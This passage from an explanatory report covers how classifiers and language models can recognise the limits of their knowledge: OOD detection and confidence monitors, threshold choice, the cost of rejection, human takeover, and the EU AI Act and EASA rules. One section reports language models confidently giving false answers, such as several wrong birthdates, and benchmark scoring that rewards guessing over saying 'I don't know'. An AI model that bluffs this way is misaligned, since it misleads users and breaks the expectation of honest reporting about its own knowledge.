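Shin and Kim had more success with a more selective distance. They argue that most feature distances measure how clearly an image belongs to one class instead of another, which the confidence already reflects. Their method therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. In what remains, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified members of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the confidence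 into percentiles, s_r and s_m, and combines them:

score = w × ln(s_m) + (1 − w) × ln(s_r)

The best weight w on confidence was between 0.70 and 0.95 for the main networks. The combined score matched or beat confidence alone in 379 of 385 test conditions and was never more than 0.0002 behind. But the gains were small, ranging from 0.0008 to 0.0088 in the table above, and were largest for the network whose confidence predicted errors least well.

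This method comes close to testing whether an input lacks the features typical of its assigned class, and the result evidently adds a little information beyond the model's confidence. Like the activation-pattern monitors, it can't catch a wrong decision on an image whose features are typical of the wrong class.

A familiarity score helps more when the inputs include novel classes. Li and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for familiarity and confidence. In one test, they chose the thresholds on CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10 images, then applied them to CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. The F1 score, which balances precision and recall for accepting correct decisions, was 24.4 with confidence alone, 24.9 with familiarity alone and 26.0 with both. Choosing thresholds on the test data would favor using two over one. This test avoids that bias, but the improvement is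 modest. Choosing both thresholds using the test images would have given 31.9, so much of the possible benefit depends on anticipating which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

### When language models should not answer

A language model can always reply "I don't know", whereas an image classifier may have no correct answer available for an apple. Even so, language models often answer when they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

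Language models have some usable information about their own errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can evaluate their own answers. A model's probabilities can therefore be informative even when its text expresses no doubt.

Kalai and colleagues trace false statements to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare this with the simpler task of classifying statements as valid or erroneous, and prove that

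err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and err_c is its error rate when its probabilities are used to classify statements as valid or erroneous. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration. For the birthday of someone absent from the training data, the model can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so err_c is close to one half. The ratio |V| / |E| is tiny, so good calibration implies that the model will nearly always produce a false date.

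A model can also get facts wrong when they appear only rarely in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will make up at least 20% of birthdays after this first stage.

The second stage could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets three of them right and scores 73, despite giving 27 wrong answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar incentive in training from human feedback, where people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

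Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend changing how the main benchmarks score uncertain answers. They doubt that adding a few tests for false statements would be enough, because models would still score higher on the other benchmarks by guessing.

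## What must be known before a decision can be placed inside or outside the knowledge limits?

A classifier's model scope is the set of inputs it decides correctly, so nobody can tell whether a new input falls inside it without knowing the correct answer. In operation, that answer is missing.

A monitor detects an observable sign, such as low confidence or an unfamiliar activation pattern, and developers use labelled examples to measure how often that sign accompanies an error. They then have to assume that this relationship still holds in operation. Checking that assumption is circular, because they would need to know that the new inputs resemble the labelled ones in every respect that affects correctness, and they can't be sure which respects those are without labelled examples of the new inputs.

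Labelling some decisions after the fact helps, but how much depends on which ones are labelled. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 decisions and catches 30 of the 50 errors. A person who rechecks only the flagged decisions will learn the alarm precision, but nothing about the 20 errors among the other 900. Rechecking a random 90 of those 900 should turn up about two errors. Finding two errors in 90 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 7.8% for the true error rate, or about 2 to 70 missed errors among the 900. Alarm recall is therefore much harder to measure than alarm precision.

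### What the estimate needs

Since model scope can only be estimated, the estimate is only as good as what goes into it. A developer needs:

- the *operating domain*, meaning the conditions in which people intend to use the system;
- labelled data that resemble those conditions;
- the base error rate under each condition;
- the precision and recall of the alarm for each kind of shift, and not just on ordinary inputs.

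An invented landing system shows why the last two have to be separate for each condition:

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Base error rate | 5% | 30% |
| Decisions with an alarm | 10% | 60% |
| Alarm precision | 30% | 40% |
| Alarm recall | 60% | 80% |
| Error rate without an alarm | 2.2% | 15% |

A decision that passes the monitor is nearly seven times as likely to be wrong in fog as without fog, even though the alarm has higher precision and recall in fog. With the same network and monitor, 2.8% of the decisions without an alarm are wrong if 10% of approaches are foggy, and 6.2% are wrong if half are. A developer can therefore use an overall error rate from a test to estimate the error rate in operation only if they know the mix of conditions in both.

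### The operating domain, the training data and the reliable region

The phrase "outside what the system knows" can refer to several boundaries, which Hodge and colleagues separate in a diagram. The largest region, W, contains everything the system could encounter. Inside it is C, the operating domain that engineers specify at the start of a project, with limits on things like rain and wind speed. M is the part of C that the model covers adequately, but it contains gaps, labelled B, where the model still makes errors.

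The traffic-sign detector from the discussion of OOD detection has a sign for each kind of gap:

| Where the input lies | Example | Cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside C | A Chinese sign shown to a European system | Use outside the intended conditions | Refusing, or extending the domain and testing again |
| Inside C, outside M | A European sign with very few training images | Too little data, or faulty data | Collecting more examples |
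| Inside M, in a gap B | A well-represented sign that the network failed to learn | Faulty or insufficient learning | Retraining, and testing on labelled signs |

A system can sometimes check the edge of C without using the network, because a clock, a rain gauge or a satellite position may be enough to show that the conditions are wrong. But such a check can reveal little about whether the network's decision is correct, as the weak results of the runway detector's design-conditions monitor showed. Finding the gaps in B takes labelled data, because the inputs in those gaps look familiar and satisfy every written condition.

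None of these regions exactly matches the model scope, because a network can make correct decisions outside M or, by luck, inside a gap. A developer wants the knowledge limits to mark out the part of the operating domain where groups of similar decisions have an acceptably low error rate. Someone has to decide which decisions count as similar and what error rate is acceptable, and neither choice follows from the data.

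The boundaries also move after deployment. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that begin to blur, mountings that start to vibrate, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain. They want engineers to specify any OOD detector in measurable terms, such as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, because "a robust OOD detector" gives developers no specific target. Because results vary so much between fog, blur and noise, the requirement should also name the shift it applies to.

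### Setting a threshold for an unknown threat

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system rejects a decision. Measures such as AUROC average over all possible thresholds, so a high value shows that a good threshold exists, but not that a developer could have found it beforehand.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how well developers can set a threshold without knowing what will go wrong. They used the same three image collections as Guérin and colleagues, two networks for each, and four monitors based on confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and bounding boxes. They tested each of the 24 combinations on ordinary images mixed with one of nine *threats*. These were again new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. The monitors had to catch the network's errors, whether or not the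 image was OOD.

For every combination and threat, they chose the threshold on four different sets of labelled images:

| Images used to set the threshold | Situation this represents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | The developer has no examples of any threat |
| Ordinary images and the threat in the test | The developer knows what is coming |
| Ordinary images and the eight other threats | The developer uses generic threats as a substitute |
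| Ordinary images and all nine threats | The developer includes the right threat among many |

No image served both to set a threshold and to test it.

They also had to decide what makes a threshold good. The usual choice, F1, balances precision and recall, and in 116 of 864 experiments it led to a monitor that rejected every image in the test. The reason is simple arithmetic. If 80% of the decisions used to set the threshold are wrong, rejecting all of them gives a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.89. Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to balance right and wrong decisions before calculating F1. The other was the *g-mean*:

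g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Specificity is the share of correct decisions that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of 0, so its g-mean is also 0. Balanced F1 produced more cautious monitors than the g-mean did. They caught more errors but also rejected more correct decisions.

Thresholds held up best when the developer had examples of the threat that appeared in the test, and generic threats were a poor substitute. Without examples of the right threat, using ordinary images alone and maximising the g-mean worked best. This beat using generic threats and balanced F1 when the researchers scored both by g-mean (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), but the two didn't differ significantly when scored by F1. Once the set contained eight other threats, adding the right one made no significant difference, presumably because the others outnumbered it.

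Dang and colleagues use a Mahalanobis monitor under an adversarial attack to illustrate the problem. The generic threats ranged from strange images that the network classified correctly to barely altered ones that it misclassified, so the scores of both correct and incorrect decisions were spread out. Maximising balanced F1 then set the threshold so low that the monitor rejected too much, and maximising the g-mean set it so high that the monitor rejected too little.

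The common shortcut of setting the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct decisions also did badly. Compared with maximising the g-mean, it gave better precision but worse recall, and a worse balance by either measure.

These comparisons use rankings over 216 cases for each measure, so they show that one approach is consistently better but not by how much. The "known threat" results are probably a best case, because the developer in the experiment had images with exactly the same blur as in the test, while a real safety analysis might predict fog but not its density. Dang and colleagues conclude that monitors can't be expected to do as well against unforeseen threats, which casts doubt on earlier results that assumed otherwise.

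### When rejection pays

F1 and the g-mean both leave out what a mistake costs. The rule that includes it is short. Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, c_e the cost of an error and c_r the cost of a rejection. Accepting the decision costs p × c_e on average, and rejecting it costs c_r. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

p × c_e > c_r, or equivalently c_e / c_r > 1 / p.

Dang and colleagues trace research on rejection back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In that paper, the best policy for a classifier with exact probabilities is to accept the most probable class only if its probability is at least 1 − c_r / c_e.

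The rule explains how rejecting a decision after an alarm can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. When the digit monitor that stores activation patterns accepted patterns up to two neurons away from a stored one (γ = 2), 31.66% of its alarms were right. Rejecting those decisions is worthwhile if an error is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a rejection. With exact matching (γ = 0), 10.70% of alarms were right, so an error has to be more than about 9.3 times as harmful.

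These break-even points compare each alarm only with having no alarm, and another setting may be better still. The next table gives the total loss for 10,000 digits, counting each rejection as a loss of 1 and using the alarm and error counts derived earlier for this monitor.

| Cost of one error | No monitor | γ = 2 | γ = 1 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **238** | 260 | 351 | 840 |
| 5 | 595 | **560** | 576 | 951 |
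| 10 | 1,190 | 1,060 | **951** | 1,136 |
| 100 | 11,900 | 10,060 | 7,701 | **4,466** |

When an error is 10 times as bad as a rejection, exact matching is better than no monitor, as the rule predicts, but γ = 1 is better still. Unlike γ = 1, exact matching rejects the 565 digits that are one neuron away from a stored pattern. Only 6.7% of those are misclassified, so rejecting them isn't worthwhile until an error is about 15 times as bad as a rejection. A developer should therefore apply the rule to each distinguishable group of decisions, not to all alarms together.

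The same applies to decisions without an alarm. With exact matching, 0.4% of them were wrong. If an error is more than about 250 times as bad as a rejection, even these decisions aren't safe enough to accept, and the rule implies that nobody should use the network on its own.

The consequences of a wrong answer also vary between users. They are minor for a visitor who wants to know the name of a bird but could be serious for a conservation agency counting an endangered species, so one fixed threshold can't suit both.

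### Why no guarantee covers a single decision

The rule requires the probability that this particular decision is wrong, but the available probabilities describe groups of decisions. For example, a digit two neurons away from the nearest stored pattern belongs to three groups. The error rate is 17.7% among digits at that distance, 10.7% among all digits without an exact match and 1.19% among all digits. The narrowest group seems the most relevant, but narrower groups contain fewer examples, so their error rates are less certain.

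In the extreme case, the group contains one input. Suppose that input has never occurred in labelled data, and imagine two worlds that agree on every labelled example but differ in whether the classifier's answer to the new input is right. Any method that judges the answer from the labelled data alone must give the same verdict in both worlds, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Repeated observations would help if the same input could have different correct answers on different occasions, as when two patients have identical measurements but different diseases. Even then, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% requires at least 59 labelled copies of the input, all classified correctly, and most photographs never occur twice.

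To get further, a developer has to assume something, usually that similar inputs have similar error rates. This can be reasonable, but it fails in cases like the earlier example of two interacting drugs. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption because it guarantees only an average error rate over all inputs.

Guarantees for groups are possible but need a lot of data. SpeciesNet, the wildlife classifier, has 2,498 categories. Showing that the error rate is below 5% for the answers in each category would take at least 59 labelled pictures per category, or about 147,000 in total, even if the system made no mistakes. One mistake in a category would raise the minimum for that category to 93.

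Detecting OOD inputs has limits of its own. Recall the example in which in-distribution inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow the same curve centred on 2. If a share α of incoming inputs is OOD, the detector that makes the fewest mistakes flags every value above

1 + ½ ln((1 − α) / α).

The best detector should flag values above 1 if half the inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), but only values above about 3.3 if one in 100 is. Ordinary training examples are all in-distribution, so they contain no information about α, the fraction of inputs that are OOD, or about where OOD values lie. So no amount of ordinary training data can determine the best detector where the two kinds of input overlap.

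*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that in several general settings no algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs reliably, and it identifies more restricted settings in which learning is possible. A detector's success therefore depends on assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, and a developer who claims success should state those assumptions.

### What happens when a person takes over

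The cost of a rejection depends on what happens next. If the system passes the decision to a person, the person takes time and may also be wrong. Let c_h be the cost of the person's time and q the probability that the person is wrong. Handing over the decision pays when

p × c_e > c_h + q × c_e, or equivalently p − q > c_h / c_e.

If the person is wrong at least as often as the system on the decisions in question, handing them over never pays.

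In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) had hoped that people would notice an AI system's mistakes on unfamiliar cases, where it applies patterns that no longer hold. Their participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release (the ICPSR dataset), whether defendants would reoffend within two years (COMPAS), or which of five professions a short online biography described (BIOS).

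The researchers created unfamiliar cases by training simple models only on defendants above an age cutoff of 25 or 26, or on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies counted as out-of-distribution. Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online and divided equally among six conditions. Some worked alone, and others received the AI's predictions and explanations, either during training only or during both training and the test. Everyone judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases.

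The accuracies of people working alone and of the AI on the same cases were:

| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release terms (ICPSR) | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession (BIOS) | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI did worse on unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, so there was some basis for an OOD alarm. But passing all the unfamiliar biographies to these participants would have raised the error rate from 23.4% to 31.6%. Doing the same in the release task would have lowered the error rate by 0.9 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than about 110 times the person's time on one case.

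Help from the AI didn't give people a clear advantage either. On familiar cases, participants did significantly worse than the AI alone in every condition and every task. On unfamiliar cases, they sometimes did slightly better than the AI in the two defendant tasks, but never significantly so, and they always did worse on biographies. Encouragingly, participants' answers in both defendant tasks matched the AI's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, though this wasn't true for biographies.

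Interactive explanations, which let participants change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed, didn't improve accuracy. But in the tasks about defendants, participants who had these explanations found the AI's help more useful and were more likely to name age and race as important features.

These participants weren't judges, and the models were simple. None of the six conditions warned participants about the unfamiliar cases, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to warnings. The results still show that a developer can't assume the person taking over will be more accurate, and has to measure q on the kind of decision the system would hand over.

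People who supervise a system also have to recognise when it is right for the wrong reasons, as with the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested this with 59 participants and a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. After each decision, participants saw five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. The AI had apparently used any feature that was the same in all five and ignored any that varied.

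Three features were relevant to danger and one, the background scenery, was not. A good system should therefore keep the relevant features the same and let the background vary. Over 128 trials, participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Feature | Average rating when the same | Average rating when varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
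| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| The person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rewarded the AI for using relevant features but didn't penalise it for using the background, although an instruction video had warned them that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images. Only five of the 59 participants rated varied backgrounds at least five points higher, while 14 preferred repeated ones. When the distance varied, participants on average rated repeated backgrounds higher, so they were most lenient about the background when the AI appeared to ignore the most important feature.

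The participants were not railway experts, and they judged whether each decision was correct before they saw the explanation. The study therefore measures opinions about the AI, not whether explanations lead people to accept or reject its decisions. It is still a reason to be cautious about monitors that list the features behind an alarm, because an operator may notice that a runway marking is missing but see nothing wrong with a decision based on the scenery.

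### Refuse, or answer with stated uncertainty?

Under NIST's Knowledge Limits principle, a system should give no judgment when its confidence is too low. Hyatt objected in a comment on the 2020 draft, arguing that people often have to take calculated risks, so an uncertain answer can be more useful than none if the stated uncertainty is close to the true uncertainty. Hyatt proposed that a system outside its confidence limit could instead produce "a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate". For the blurred bird, Hyatt suggested that the system might report that the image shows a bird, give probabilities for the species that fit the colouring, and rule out the others.

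Hyatt's example is a system that gives 50% to answer A, 25% to B and 5% to each of five others. Suppose the answers are bird species, and only A and B are protected. A builder deciding whether to stop work may need to know only that the bird has a 75% chance of being protected. A researcher recording the exact species would discard answer A, since it is as likely to be wrong as right. If the system refuses to answer, it withholds the probabilities from both of them, including the builder who could have used them.

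The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, was stricter in its comments on the same draft and considered a probability alone inadequate to meet the principle. A typical classifier is built on the assumption that the correct answer is one of its training classes, so a bird classifier shown an apple still gives probabilities that add up to 100% across bird species. The institute wanted NIST to also point developers to other methods, including out-of-distribution detection.

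The two comments conflict less than they seem to. Hyatt's wording kept the condition that a system operate only where its designers intended, so the system would still refuse the apple. The blurred bird remains in dispute. The case for stating uncertainty there is good if someone has checked the system's calibration on similarly blurred pictures. Without such a check, the probabilities may be badly wrong, as they were for the network that classified house numbers as animals or vehicles with an average confidence of 80%. NIST's final principle still requires sufficient confidence.

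A person can weigh a 50% chance, but some systems must make a yes-or-no choice. An automatic landing system, for example, must either use a runway position or reject it. Its designers must therefore set the threshold for using a position, which requires knowing how bad an error would be and how bad an abandoned landing would be.

### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to give organisations using its system instructions that state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy users can expect, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include specifications for the input data. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the provider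 must declare the accuracy and how it was measured. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this.

These duties cover much of the information needed to estimate the knowledge limits, especially the intended conditions and the base error rate. But neither article requires a system to estimate the uncertainty of each decision, detect OOD inputs or reject doubtful decisions, and neither sets a minimum accuracy.

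The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so they don't apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

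The amendments did not change the text of Articles 13 and 15, as the list in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But the amendments allow the European Commission to limit the duties in those articles for some products if other European law already gives at least the same protection.

Providers also lack most of the technical standards that would explain how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

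Articles 13 and 15 don't apply directly to aircraft, but the European Union must take the same requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) published proposed specifications for this purpose in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026.

EASA asks for evidence that a system performs safely within its declared operational domain. It suggests that regulators ask where the domain's boundaries lie, what the system should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, and how operators will notice data drift after deployment. It also warns that placing a human in the loop isn't enough on its own, which fits the results on people taking over from an AI.

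The guidance also covers monitoring during flight. Valentin and colleagues write that EASA wants developers to monitor a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation. Their own check for runway features is meant to cover the internal representation.

Aviation's safety targets are too strict to verify by testing alone. For large passenger aircraft, the target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight. Developers therefore also need evidence about how they chose the data, how the model works and where its domain ends.

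*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA makes the operational domain central to its guidance but gives developers no further instructions for defining one. The paper proposes a framework for doing so.
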